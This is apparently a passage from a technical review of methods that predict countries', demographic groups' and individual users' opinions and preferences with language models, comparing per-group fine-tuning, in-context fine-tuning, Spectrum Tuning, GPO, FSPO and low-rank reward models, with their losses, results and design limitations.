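Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, trained a separate reward model for each of seven countries: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. Their data come from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from many countries rated language models' replies. Each training example is a pair of replies to the same prompt, one of which a rater from the country scored higher. The loss rewards a larger gap between the two scores:

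Loss = − average of log σ( s(preferred reply) − s(other reply) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns the gap into a probability. This loss needs only the order of the two replies, while the squared-error version needs a share for each answer.

Each country's model started from a global reward model, already trained on general preference data. With the smaller of two global models, training on all of a country's pairs raised accuracy on new pairs from 58.6% to 62.1%, averaged over the seven countries. With the larger, Tülu 3 8B, accuracy rose only from 62.6% to 62.9%. South Africa's accuracy fell with both. Country-specific training seems to add less when the starting model is better.

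Oh and colleagues looked separately at pairs on which a country's raters disagreed with the smaller global model. That model gets all of these wrong by definition. After training on the country's full data, the new model got only 27% of them right, so it still missed most of what set the raters apart, though some of these disagreements are noise. In one of the most extreme cases, the reply was about slicing a cheesecake and ended in stray program code.

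Oh and colleagues' own method, SCPO, discards many of the pairs on which the global model already agrees with the country and gives less weight to those on which it strongly disagrees. With tuned settings, it reached 63.4% accuracy on the smaller model. Discarding pairs without the weighting reduced accuracy to 46.9%, worse than chance, probably because nearly every remaining example trained the model to contradict its starting point. On Tülu 3, accuracy fell to 39.1%, and they suspect that the larger model overfits when trained on fewer pairs. Within the range they tested, the number of pairs mattered less than which pairs were kept. In the weighted version, dropping a random 42% of the pairs lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

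The study also tested the models on GlobalOpinionQA, where SCPO's average alignment score was 0.897, compared with 0.833 for GPO and 0.830 for the global model. The test covered only Chile, Australia, Mexico and Canada, which the researchers chose because SCPO had done well there on PRISM, and GPO scored higher than SCPO in Australia. They don't report how many pairs each country supplied or test a few-shot prompt, so the study can't show how many examples training needs to outperform prompting. The results do show that training on one country's chat ratings can improve predictions of that country's survey answers.

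### The cost of one model per group

After studying groups, Zhao and colleagues turned to individual users, with data from 15 surveys. They tested the two per-group methods on only one of these surveys because training separate models for about a thousand people was impractical.

Small adapters solve the storage problem. A full copy of Llama 2 13B takes up about 26 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a thousand copies would need 26 terabytes. A rank-12 adapter for two 5,120 by 5,120 matrices in each of the model's 40 layers takes up about 20 megabytes, so a thousand adapters need about 20 gigabytes. One copy of the base model can then serve every group by switching adapters. Training adapters also takes less memory, and *Polypersona* reports using about 65% less graphics memory. For a few dozen countries or parties, the total resources needed may be acceptable, especially since an adapted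 model can answer each new question without a long prompt of examples.

Even with adapters, each group needs its own training run for every new base model, and the right settings can vary from group to group. Longer training can also erode the model's earlier knowledge. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation*, accuracy on the new task kept rising with more training data, but the model got worse at answering general-knowledge questions from about 400 training steps onward. That loss matters here because the model needs general knowledge to predict a group's views on unfamiliar subjects.

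Adapters also do not help with a shortage of data. Narrower demographic categories contain fewer respondents (*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, 2026), so a model trained on only one such group learns the sampling error along with the opinions.

Huang and colleagues reduce this problem by no longer keeping groups strictly separate. After ordinary fine-tuning, a second stage estimates how answers shift when one characteristic changes, such as from rural to urban, using all the pairs of groups that differ only in that characteristic. It then corrects the prediction for the smaller group in each pair. On the same-question test, this lowered the average distance to between 0.103 and 0.113, clearly better than the 0.135 of the training samples. They estimate that the method cuts the real survey data needed for a given accuracy by 53% to 69%.

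## The case for training a language model across many groups

Per-group training starts from scratch with every group, although much of what the model has to learn is the same each time. Training on many groups can instead teach a model once how a group's answers to some questions bear on its answers to others. The weights then stay fixed, and only the prompt changes for a new group, with a few context examples or just the group's name. If this works, the crossing point for a new group could be a single example, because the learning that needs many examples has already taken place on other groups' data.

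### In-context fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues tested in-context fine-tuning as a rival to GPO. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Split the groups. The researchers use 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups for training and keep the rest for testing. With 22 US groups, that makes roughly 9, 13 or 18 training groups.
2. Build the prompts. For each training group, they divide the questions into context questions and query questions. Each prompt is an ordinary few-shot prompt, with several context questions and one query question, and it never names the group.
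3. Train on sampled answers. They sample answers to the query question from the group's distribution, as in per-group fine-tuning, and train the model to give them after that prompt.
4. Test on unseen groups. They put a new group's context examples into the same prompt format and leave the weights alone.

The loss is the one for per-group fine-tuning, except that the prediction also depends on the group's context examples, c_g, and the average runs over all the training groups, g:

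Loss = − average over (g, q, r) of log p_ψ(r | q, c_g)

A model trained across many groups has to use the context examples to reach the lowest loss. Suppose 70% of one training group and 30% of another choose "agree" on a two-option question. A model that ignores the context examples does best by predicting 50% for both groups, which gives an average loss of 0.693. A model that uses each group's other answers to tell the groups apart can predict 70% and 30%, which lowers the loss to 0.611.

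With only nine training groups, however, the model could learn to recognise those nine instead of learning a rule that works for new groups. Testing on unseen groups should reveal this, but the US groups share many members. Countries make a cleaner test, although using 40% of the 14 countries gives only about six training groups. Even so, in-context fine-tuning ranked second or third among the methods Zhao and colleagues compared.

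Training on sampled answers is nearly as accurate as training on the full distribution of answers if there are enough samples. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, compared several ways of training Llama 2 7B to predict US groups' answers. Training only on each group's most popular answer gave a Wasserstein distance of 0.163 on OpinionQA. Training on fifty copies of each question, with answers in proportion to the group's shares, reduced it to 0.110, and a hundred copies reduced it to 0.107. Training directly on the full distribution gave 0.106 and needed far less computation.

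### What instruction tuning does to the use of examples

Most models that people prompt have undergone instruction tuning, which trains a pretrained model to follow requests and hold a conversation. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) found that this often weakens in-context steerability, a model's ability to adjust its predictions to examples that carry information it could not have known, such as one person's earlier survey answers. They distinguish this from using examples only to bring out a skill the model already has, such as translation.

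The researchers compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three models: Google's Gemma 3 12B, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They took the tests from a collection of more than 90 tasks, built from over 40 data sources, that includes survey answers, chat preferences and numbers drawn from a random distribution. To be fair to the instruction-tuned models, they tried three prompt formats and kept the best result.

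In 76 comparisons on tasks with a fixed set of answers, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35, raised it in 7, and made no significant difference in 33 (the published counts add up to 75). Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to the aim of instruction tuning. On eight tests of general capability that also put examples in the prompt, instruction tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The harm therefore seems specific to tasks that require steering. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may give a model expectations too strong for a few examples to override, but leave the cause to future work.

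Suh and colleagues saw a similar pattern when the prompt named the group but gave no examples. Pretrained Llama 2 7B had a distance of 0.173 on OpinionQA. The chat version had a distance of 0.308, much worse than a uniform guess at 0.178, because it put most of its probability on one option letter. Training on survey data brought the two versions almost level, at 0.106 for the pretrained version and 0.109 for the chat version, but the chat version still did clearly worse on questions from a different survey.

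Instruction tuning may partly explain the low few-shot scores in the 2023 experiments, since both models that Zhao and colleagues prompted had undergone it. A pretrained model given the same examples might have been harder to beat.

### Spectrum Tuning

To repair the damage, Sorensen and colleagues train models on sequences from many tasks. A sequence opens with a description of the task, followed by a series of inputs and outputs in random order. For a survey respondent, each input is a question and each output is that person's answer. The loss counts every output but none of the descriptions or inputs. With z for the description, x for inputs and y for outputs:

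Loss = − sum over j of log p(y_j | z, x_1, y_1, ..., x_(j−1), y_(j−1), x_j)

One respondent with 20 answers gives the model practice at predicting with every number of examples from zero to 19. In a fifth of the sequences, the researchers omit the description and skip the loss on the first output, because the model has no information about the task at that point. They start from the pretrained weights and go through the 38,800 training sequences only once to avoid overfitting.

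Zhao and colleagues' in-context fine-tuning trains the model only on the answer at the end of each prompt. When Sorensen and colleagues limited their own method in this way, predictions from examples were barely less accurate, but predictions from a description alone got much worse, with the average Jensen-Shannon divergence (the squared distance) rising from 0.069 to 0.103.

The test tasks came from data sources not used in training. One task used individual respondents from the World Values Survey. Its prompts included 1 to 21 of the person's own answers, and the published scores are averages across all those numbers of examples. Another task used GlobalOpinionQA, with no examples in the prompt.

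| Model | Version | World Values Survey: accuracy (%) | World Values Survey: loss (lower is better) | GlobalOpinionQA: divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Spectrum-tuned | 42.6 | 1.36 | 0.077 |
| | Pretrained | 42.1 | 1.50 | 0.094 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 40.4 | 4.10 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3-14B | Spectrum-tuned | 44.3 | 1.48 | 0.090 |
| | Pretrained | 41.1 | 1.74 | 0.088 |
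| | Instruction-tuned | 40.6 | 4.35 | 0.274 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Spectrum-tuned | 41.7 | 1.42 | 0.091 |
| | Pretrained | 41.6 | 1.57 | 0.108 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 39.4 | 1.76 | 0.163 |

The accuracies are similar, but the losses differ widely for Gemma and Qwen. If the losses use natural logarithms, Gemma typically assigned a person's actual answer a probability of about 26% after Spectrum tuning, about 22% when only pretrained, and less than 2% after instruction tuning. Instruction tuning had little effect on which answer a model ranked highest, but it made the model assign far too much probability to that answer.

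All these figures come from the probabilities the models assign to answers, rather than percentages the models write out, so the divergences in the table probably understate how much information the instruction-tuned models contain about countries.

Spectrum Tuning often does no better than the pretrained models. Across five tasks with fixed answers and three models, its loss was lower in 14 of 15 comparisons, but its accuracy was tied in 10, higher in 3 and lower in 2. On tasks with free-text answers, it tied in 28 of 33 comparisons, did better in 4 and did worse in 1. With no examples, it came closer to the true distribution in 10 of 21 comparisons, tied in 10 and did worse in 1. Few-shot prompting of a pretrained model is therefore a strong alternative. Because the scores average over different numbers of examples, they can't show at what number Spectrum Tuning overtakes few-shot prompting.

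The results also depended on the training data. With a tenth as many sequences, the average divergence was 0.086, no better than the pretrained models' 0.083. The same number of sequences from tasks with a single right answer raised it to 0.111, so practice with the prompt format is not enough. Starting from instruction-tuned rather than pretrained weights left the divergence at 0.069 and raised the loss on fixed-answer tasks by only 8%, so most of the harm from instruction tuning seems to be reversible if the weights are available for further training.

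### Learning to read a single user's preferences

The same approach can adapt a chatbot's replies. In few-shot preference optimization (FSPO), the context examples are a user's earlier choices between pairs of replies, and the model has to answer a new question in a way that user will like. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) used FSPO to train Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on over a million preferences that language models had generated for invented users.

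Each training step puts several of one user's choices in the prompt and tests the model on another pair from the same user. Let h be how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred reply than that of the rejected one, compared with the starting model. In the version that did best, the loss is:

Loss = average of ( h − 1/(2β) )²

The constant β sets the target size of the gap. Each choice provides very little information, since eight yes-or-no choices can distinguish at most 2⁸ = 256 kinds of user.

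In a test on film, television and book reviews, the prompt contained four or eight choices per user. A language model judged whether each method's review suited the user better than one from the unadapted model. The table gives the win rates for types of user that appeared in training and for "interpolated" types in between.

| Method | Training types, 4 choices | Training types, 8 choices | Interpolated types, 4 choices | Interpolated types, 8 choices |
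|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 66.6% | 69.1% | 61.9% | 59.1% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred replies | 66.5% | 65.6% | 66.1% | 70.7% |
| FSPO | 78.4% | 80.4% | 71.3% | 73.6% |

FSPO was already ahead of prompting at four examples, the smallest number in the table. The method in the middle row also trains across users with their choices in the prompt, but it only makes preferred replies more likely, without contrasting them with rejected ones. It did no better than prompting for the training types. It also did no better in a broader test with 1,500 invented users, where its win rate was 62.8%, compared with 63.2% for few-shot prompting and 82.6% for FSPO. Training across many users evidently also requires a suitable objective.

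Ordinary preference training with the same type of loss reached a win rate of 72.4% in that test, so a good part of FSPO's lead over prompting may come from learning what users like in general. When the model also wrote a description of the user before replying, the win rate rose to 90.3%, close to the 90.9% for an unadapted model given the user's true description.

Singh and colleagues then recruited 50 people, who first chose between pairs of replies to supply the examples and then compared new replies, across 11 questions in all. Participants preferred FSPO's reply to the unadapted model's 68.2% of the time, and to the reply of a model fine-tuned on varied viewpoints 72.3% of the time. This suggests that training on invented users can carry over to real ones. But the human study did not include few-shot prompting with the same examples, so we can't tell from it whether the training was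 necessary. The main experiments also cover topics such as travel rather than questions of values such as abortion, on which people may be harder to predict.

### Predicting a group from its name

Suh and colleagues leave out the context examples altogether. Their training prompt states one fact about the group, such as the region where its members live, and then poses a survey question. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the group's real distribution and the model's:

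Loss = average over (q, g) of Σ P(a | q, g) log [ P(a | q, g) / P̂(a | q, g) ]

As before, P is the group's distribution and P̂ is the prediction. The sum is over the answer options a. The training data, SubPOP, pair 3,229 Pew questions with the 22 US groups that Zhao and colleagues used, giving about 70,000 distributions. The tests use OpinionQA and 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which is run by an institution other than Pew.

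The table gives the Wasserstein distance, where lower is better. All four models are pretrained. The last row gives the distance between the original survey results and a resampled set of the survey's own respondents, which is about as close as any method could get.

| Model | OpinionQA: name only | OpinionQA: name and 5 examples | OpinionQA: trained, name only | General Social Survey: name only | General Social Survey: name and 5 examples | General Social Survey: trained, name only |
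|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.217 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.175 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.174 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.166 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.182 | 0.096 |
| Uniform guess | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.208 | 0.208 | 0.208 |
| Resampled respondents | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

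Suh and colleagues report that training cut the distance by 32% to 46% on OpinionQA and by 39% to 42% on the General Social Survey, compared with the best alternative. The averages in the table give reductions of 32% to 40% and 34% to 42%, respectively. Either way, a trained model that saw only the group's name did much better than an untrained one given five of the group's real results.

The prompted baseline is weak, though. With examples, the models had to write percentages in a strict data format, which pretrained models have had little training on. The name-only scores come from token probabilities, so the two prompted columns differ in how the answers were obtained as well as in the examples. Meister and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models for written percentages both with and without examples, and found that five examples helped in every case.

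"No examples" also needs qualifying for these 22 groups. The prompt contained none, but the model had already trained on each group's answers to more than 3,000 other questions. The 23 groups whose names did not appear in training, such as age bands, independents and Buddhists, are a better test. Training Llama 2 7B closed an average of 43.1% of the gap between the name-only score and the resampling limit for these groups, compared with 46.7% for the 22 training groups. For people aged 18 to 29, the distance fell from 0.185 to 0.096. The gains were smallest for people who listed their race as "other" (27.5%) and for Orthodox Christians (29.8%).

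Many people in the newly named groups also belonged to groups used in training, because the groups overlap. A model could also improve on all these groups just by learning how Americans as a whole answer Pew's questions.

To rule out that explanation, Suh and colleagues checked whether changing the group's name in the prompt changed the predictions in the right way. In the real data, the more two groups differ in education, the more their answers differ. After training on only two of six education levels, the model reproduced this pattern across all six, which it had not done before training. The training therefore taught the model something about what group labels mean, at least within the United States. Suh and colleagues did not test whether the training would help with Nigeria.

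More data kept helping, but with diminishing returns. Training on a random quarter of SubPOP produced 72% to 78% of the full improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate from this trend that Mistral 7B would need 25 times as much data, or about 1.75 million distributions, to reduce its error from 0.096 to 0.07. That is a reduction of about 7% each time the data doubles. The strongest model also improved least on OpinionQA, by 0.044 compared with 0.067 for Llama 2 7B, which suggests that this training may help less as models improve.

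### Survey-trained models on social-media polls

Survey training may also teach a model habits that do not suit other settings. *MindVote* (Mao, Tao and Wang, 2025) tests this on 12 general-purpose models and three of the models that Suh and colleagues had trained. It uses 3,918 polls from Reddit and the Chinese platform Weibo, half of them translations of the other half. Each poll's prompt includes background on the platform's users, the topic and recent events.

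Scores are one minus the Wasserstein distance, so higher is better, and a uniform guess gets 0.701. The survey-trained version of each model scored lower than the general-purpose version: 0.805 against 0.844 for Llama 3 70B, 0.774 against 0.807 for Llama 2 13B, and 0.782 against 0.808 for Mistral 7B. Mao and colleagues conclude that training on surveys, which strip away social context, harms a model's ability to predict opinion elsewhere.

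The comparison can't show that the survey data caused the difference, because the general-purpose models had undergone instruction tuning, while the survey-trained ones were built directly on pretrained models. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and a structured table of percentages, which favours models that can follow instructions, and the survey-trained models had been trained only to choose an option letter. Two of the three survey-trained models did slightly better than their general-purpose counterparts at picking the most popular answer. A fair test would run the same pretrained models on the polls before and after survey training. The results do show that a model trained this way can't simply replace a general-purpose one when the questions and the prompt change.

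Mao and colleagues also gave models a poll on its own, with background information, or with example polls but no background. Background improved every model's predictions, in most cases by more than the examples did. The effect of examples varied by model.

That challenges the idea that a group's recorded answers are the best thing to put in a prompt, but social-media polls differ from surveys because each poll attracts its own voters. Results from other polls therefore reveal less about that poll's voters than ten Nigerian survey results reveal about Nigerians. The background can also nearly reveal the answer. For a poll asking how threatened people felt by AI replacing their jobs, it mentioned a spike in layoffs caused by AI that was making workers feel insecure. The experiment also didn't include a prompt with both background and examples, which a researcher who had both would use.

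## The case for a separate preference model trained across groups

In-context fine-tuning adjusts a language model with billions of parameters, most of which have little to do with opinion surveys. Without this tuning, the model can already represent the meaning of questions and answers. It has been trained much less to predict a group's answer to one question from the group's answers to others, and a far smaller network can learn to do this. The language model then stays unchanged and only gives the smaller network a representation of the text's meaning.

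A separate preference module is faster to train. On the country data, in-context fine-tuning took Zhao and colleagues about 4.7 times as long as GPO. The module also outputs shares directly, so a researcher doesn't have to choose between token probabilities and written percentages. Its designers can build in facts about the task that a language model would have to learn, such as that the order of a group's survey results doesn't matter.

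### How GPO predicts a group's answers

GPO first turns each answer option, together with its question, into a vector. The language model processes the combined text, and GPO averages the embeddings of all the tokens. With Llama 2 13B, the vector has 5,120 numbers. The model does this only once per option, because Nigerians and Egyptians answer the same questions and GPO can use the same vectors for both groups.

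GPO then adds the share of the group that chose each option to that option's vector as one extra number. If 40% of Nigerians chose "A great deal", GPO appends 0.40 to the vector for that option, which enters the preference module as a single token. Ten context examples with four options each become 40 tokens, however long the questions are.

The module is a transformer, like the language model, but it has only six layers. Each training step randomly splits one group's data into context points, which include the group's share, and targets, which have a 0 in place of the share the module has to predict. All options of a question go on the same side of the split, since otherwise the module could find a missing share by subtracting the visible ones from 100%. Because the split changes at every step, one group's data provide a very large number of different prediction tasks. The number of context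 points varies from 10 to 100, so training never includes cases with fewer than 10.

Let x be the vector for a question and answer, y the group's share, and θ the module's parameters. For a group g with n points, of which the first m are context, the loss is:

Loss = − average over (g, m) of Σ log p_θ(y_i | x_i, x_1, y_1, ..., x_m, y_m)

The sum runs over the targets, from i = m + 1 to n. The loss falls as the module gives more probability to the group's real shares. To use the trained module on a new group, the researcher supplies the group's context examples and the new questions, without changing any weights.

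Finally, GPO applies a softmax to the predictions for each question, the same step that can flatten the per-group reward model's predictions. Zhao and colleagues don't specify whether GPO's training includes this step. If it does, the module can learn raw outputs that the softmax converts into the right shares without flattening them.

### The attention mask and the missing positions

Attention lets each token in a transformer draw on information from other tokens, and a mask determines which ones. In GPO, context points attend to each other, while targets attend to the context points but not to other targets. Without this restriction, a prediction of Nigerian views on religion could change because the researcher also asked for a prediction about trade.

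The mask treats the targets as independent given the context. Answers to related questions tend to be correlated, but Zhao and colleagues found that modelling these correlations did not noticeably improve the results.

Transformers normally add a positional encoding to each token to mark its place in the sequence, because word order matters in text. GPO leaves this out, so it makes the same prediction whatever order the survey results come in, whereas a few-shot prompt gives them to the language model in one particular order. Without positional encodings, the module couldn't tell which share belonged to which answer if the vector and the share were separate tokens. GPO avoids this by joining them into one token.

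### Testing the design

Zhao and colleagues ran three ablations, tests that remove or replace one part of a method. One replaced GPO's transformer with a standard one that has positional encodings and a causal mask, which restricts each token's attention to earlier tokens. Another added an embedded description of the group to every token. The table gives the alignment scores for three training set sizes, with Alpaca 7B as the language model.

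| Test | Version | 40% of groups | 60% of groups | 80% of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | GPO | 0.798 | 0.820 | 0.799 |
| | Standard transformer | 0.780 | 0.782 | 0.772 |
| Group description | GPO | 0.920 | 0.926 | 0.946 |
| | GPO with description | 0.900 | 0.916 | 0.926 |

In the architecture test, GPO's design gains between 0.018 and 0.038. The test changes the mask and the positional encoding together, so it can't show how much each contributes. The published caption lists both GlobalOpinionQA and OpinionQA as the data source, but the results probably come from GlobalOpinionQA, because GPO's scores are far below its OpinionQA scores in the other test.

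The group description made predictions worse at every size. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the module lacks the world knowledge to interpret a description of an unfamiliar group. It sees at most about 18 descriptions in training, and it can't learn from those what "Hindu" implies about opinions on taxes. Suh and colleagues found that training on some group names improved predictions for others, but in their study a language model processed the names. GPO predicts without the language model, so it can't use the knowledge that makes persona prompting work. Zhao and colleagues propose that future work start the module from a pretrained language model to recover some of that knowledge.

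The third ablation compared ways of condensing the text into an embedding, using OpinionQA and 80% of the groups. The average over all tokens scored 0.946, the last token's embedding 0.903, and the two joined 0.942. The largest gap, 0.043, was bigger than the difference made by either of the other changes.

### From predicted preferences to generated text

GPO predicts how a group will answer, but the language model's own replies stay the same.

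Zhao and colleagues propose two ways to use the module in text generation. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes several replies and the module picks the one it predicts the group will like most. If the group's examples are ratings, the module predicts a rating for each reply. If they are choices between two replies, it compares every pair and picks the reply that wins most often, so ten replies require 45 comparisons. Alternatively, the module can serve as a reward model for reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights. The model then no longer has to write and compare several candidates for each reply, but every group would again need its own training run and adapted model.

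They test neither method. All their experiments use multiple-choice questions, and a module trained on short survey answers has not been trained to judge whole paragraphs. Training it to do so would require many groups' ratings of longer replies, which opinion surveys don't provide.

### Inferring a user's type from a few choices

Other researchers have built similar modules for users, using choices between pairs of options as the context examples. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural process, a type of network that learns to predict new cases from a set of observations without retraining. GPO's transformer builds on the same line of research.

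Their reward model has two parts. An encoder converts each of the user's choices into a vector, averages the vectors and turns the average into a summary of the user, z. A decoder then gives every option y a reward that depends on z. With h₁ and h₂ for the two stages of the encoder, g for the decoder and σ for the logistic function:

z = h₂( average of h₁(preferred option, rejected option) )

Probability that the user prefers y₁ to y₂ = σ( g(y₁, z) − g(y₂, z) )

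Averaging makes the order of the choices irrelevant and lets the model accept any number of them. In training, the model receives between zero and ten of a user's choices and predicts 20 choices, including the ones it received.

Kobalczyk and colleagues first tested it on an artificial problem in which each option is a number y between 0 and 1. There are two equally common types of user. Both prefer higher numbers up to 0.5. Above 0.5, the first type still prefers higher numbers (the reward is 2y), while the second prefers lower ones (the reward is 1 − y). Users always choose the option with the higher reward. The table compares the model's accuracy on new pairs with the best accuracy any method could reach.

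| Choices in the context | Model's accuracy | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.2% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 88.2% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 97.2% | almost 100% |

The last column follows from the set-up. If the two options come from random draws, the types disagree about half of all pairs. A model that knows nothing about the user gets the undisputed pairs right and, by guessing, half of the disputed ones, so its accuracy is 75%. Only a choice on a disputed pair reveals the user's type, and one such choice is enough. After k choices, the probability that the type is still unknown is ½ᵏ, so the best possible accuracy is 1 − ¼ × ½ᵏ.

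The model's accuracy rose by 4.8 percentage points with the first choice, but by only about 0.7 points per choice between the fifth and the tenth. It needed three choices to do about as well as an ideal method does with one, and ten to match that method with three. Yet this problem is unusually easy, because the model only has to find the answer to one yes-or-no question, users never make mistakes, and every new user belongs to one of the two types in the training data. Predicting Nigerian opinion is harder because it isn't one of two known patterns and survey results include sampling error.

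The examples also have to be informative. Kobalczyk and colleagues calculate how often an ideal method would misidentify the type after one choice if half the users pick the more helpful reply and half the more honest one. With ρ for the correlation between the two qualities:

Error rate = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ) / 2π

When helpfulness and honesty are uncorrelated, the error rate is 25%. At a correlation of 0.7 it is 37%, because the more helpful reply is usually also the more honest one, so choosing it doesn't reveal the user's motive. By the same reasoning, an ideal method would need six choices to bring the error rate below 1% if the types disagree on half of all pairs, but 14 if they disagree on a quarter. A survey question that every country answers alike is similarly uninformative about Nigeria. Consistent with this, Mahbub and colleagues found that four well-chosen answers helped with Nigeria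 far more than four random ones.

Kobalczyk and colleagues tested their model on real text from UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot replies scored for helpfulness, honesty and other qualities. Half of the simulated users always chose the more helpful reply, and half chose the more honest one. The researchers kept only pairs on which the two types disagreed, so a single model for everyone was right 50% of the time. Given ten of a user's choices, their model nearly matched separate models trained on only one type. It also did so with a third type, users who value truthfulness. When users weighed the qualities in different proportions, its accuracy improved with more choices. Training on data in which the types disagreed on only half the pairs made the model significantly worse.

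They also used the user summary to adjust the internal activity of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. As the number of choices grew, the model became better at favouring the reply the user would prefer. The test used existing pairs of replies, so it doesn't establish that users would like the text the adapted model writes.

### A user as a short list of weights

The neural process learns its own way to summarise a user. Low-rank reward models use a simpler summary, based on the assumption that everyone's preferences combine the same few underlying tastes in different proportions. In the version of Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, a user's reward for a reply is a weighted sum of B shared base functions:

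Reward = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + ... + w_B R_B

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose there are two base functions, brevity and warmth. One reply scores 3 for brevity and 1 for warmth, and another scores 1 and 4. For a user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the rewards are 2.6 and 1.6, and the logistic function turns the gap of 1.0 into a 73% probability of choosing the first reply. For a user with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the rewards are 1.6 and 3.1, and the probability falls to 18%.

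In practice, the base functions have no names, and LoRe learns them together with the weights of the training users. For a new user, it keeps the base functions fixed and fits only the weights. With ten base functions, it has nine numbers to estimate. A separate linear reward model on the same embeddings would have 4,096, so it would be much more likely to overfit when there are few examples.

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), which uses the same kind of weighted sum, usually with two base functions. Its main addition is a learned starting point for the weights. In each round of training, MRM starts from shared weights, adjusts them slightly using 10% of a user's choices, and checks the result on the other 90%. It then changes the starting weights and the base functions so that the same small adjustment would have worked better. Users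 whose choices remain hard to predict count for more in training. For a new user, MRM makes the same kind of adjustment from the learned starting point.

The table shows how accurately both methods predict new users' choices, alongside the accuracy of a shared model that makes the same predictions for everyone. The Reddit data contain people's choices between two summaries of a post. The MRM figures are for the version that uses the same embeddings as most of the methods it is compared with.

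| Method | Data | Examples per new user | Accuracy | Shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | Simulated users, each close to one of ten types | 9 | 93.3% | 86.4% |
| LoRe | Simulated users with more even preferences | 9 | 96.1% | 93.1% |
| LoRe | Reddit summaries | 50 | 66.2% | 60.0% |
| LoRe | PRISM | about 4 | 71.0% | 61.0% |
| MRM | Reddit summaries | 50 | 69.0% | 67.8% |
| MRM | PRISM | about 3 conversations | 64.9% | 64.2% |

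Both methods improved as the number of examples grew. However, the simulated users are ideal for LoRe because their preferences are weighted sums of the scores from ten existing reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes.

The results for real people conflict. Bose and colleagues report that about four examples raised accuracy on PRISM by ten percentage points. When Cai and colleagues ran the same method, LoRe, it reached only 63.1%, below the shared model's 64.2%, and GPO only equalled the shared model. Both studies split nearly the same number of PRISM users in half and averaged over 20 random splits, so the test design doesn't explain the difference. Until someone explains it, the ten-point gain is not a safe estimate of what four examples can add.

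MRM's gain over the shared model on PRISM was 0.7 points, or 1.0 with newer embeddings. Its accuracy fell from 64.9% to 63.1% without the learned starting point, so the starting point matters more than the choice of a weighted sum. A prompting method that has a language model write a description of the user from the same choices reached 63.4% on PRISM and 66.3% on the Reddit data. MRM scored higher on both, though only slightly on PRISM, and the prompting method was tested on only a quarter of each user's test data.

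### Choosing which questions to ask

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) adds a way to choose the examples. Its method, PReF, also represents a user as weights on shared base functions. After each answer, it updates the weights and shows the user the pair of replies for which its prediction is least certain. Fifteen answers collected this way were more useful than 40 answers to random questions.

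The main comparison used 84 simulated users, each with two traits, such as preferring concise and formal replies. PReF scored 77% after five answers, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty. An earlier method that, like the neural process, encodes a user's choices as a vector scored about the same after five answers (78%) but only 80% after both ten and twenty. Shenfeld and colleagues describe these figures inconsistently, as AUC-ROC (the probability of ranking a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one) in the text and as win rates against unpersonalised replies in the caption.

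PReF needed about 25 times fewer answers than a separate reward model for each user, which took more than 500 comparisons to reach its full performance. On PRISM, the researchers also compared PReF with prompts containing participants' descriptions of how they wanted a chatbot to behave. Replies based on these prompts beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time, compared with 76.7% for PReF after five answers and 80.2% after ten. A language model judged the replies in place of the participants. The prompts contained no examples of a participant's choices, so the comparison doesn't show the number of examples at which PReF and few-shot prompting perform equally well.

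Shenfeld and colleagues then tested PReF on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. The volunteers first compared 15 pairs of replies. For new prompts, GPT-4o revised its original reply in many different styles, and PReF picked the revision with the highest predicted reward, the same best-of-n approach that Zhao and colleagues propose for GPO. Volunteers preferred the chosen revision to the original 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). The study did not include a comparison with a revision picked without regard to the user, so some of that advantage may come from the revision itself.

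### From users to groups

None of these four user studies tested a country or a demographic group, so applying their results to groups is an inference. Groups should be easier than individual users in some respects. A user's choice between two replies gives at most one yes-or-no answer, while a group's result on a four-option question gives three independent percentages. PReF also needs several people to judge the same pairs to learn its base functions. Surveys have this overlap because everyone answers the same questions, but few collections of chatbot ratings do, and Shenfeld and colleagues had to fill the gap with simulated answers.

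A group doesn't behave like a single user with the group's average preferences. Suppose 80% of a group slightly prefer reply A, with a reward gap of 1, and 20% strongly prefer reply B, with a gap of 9. The average gap is 1 in favour of B, so a reward model with the group's average weights predicts that 27% will choose A. About 58% actually will, because the logistic function limits how much one person's strong preference can count. GPO avoids this error by predicting the group's shares directly. A low-rank model could do the same if a researcher fitted its weights to those shares instead of averaging the weights of the group's members.

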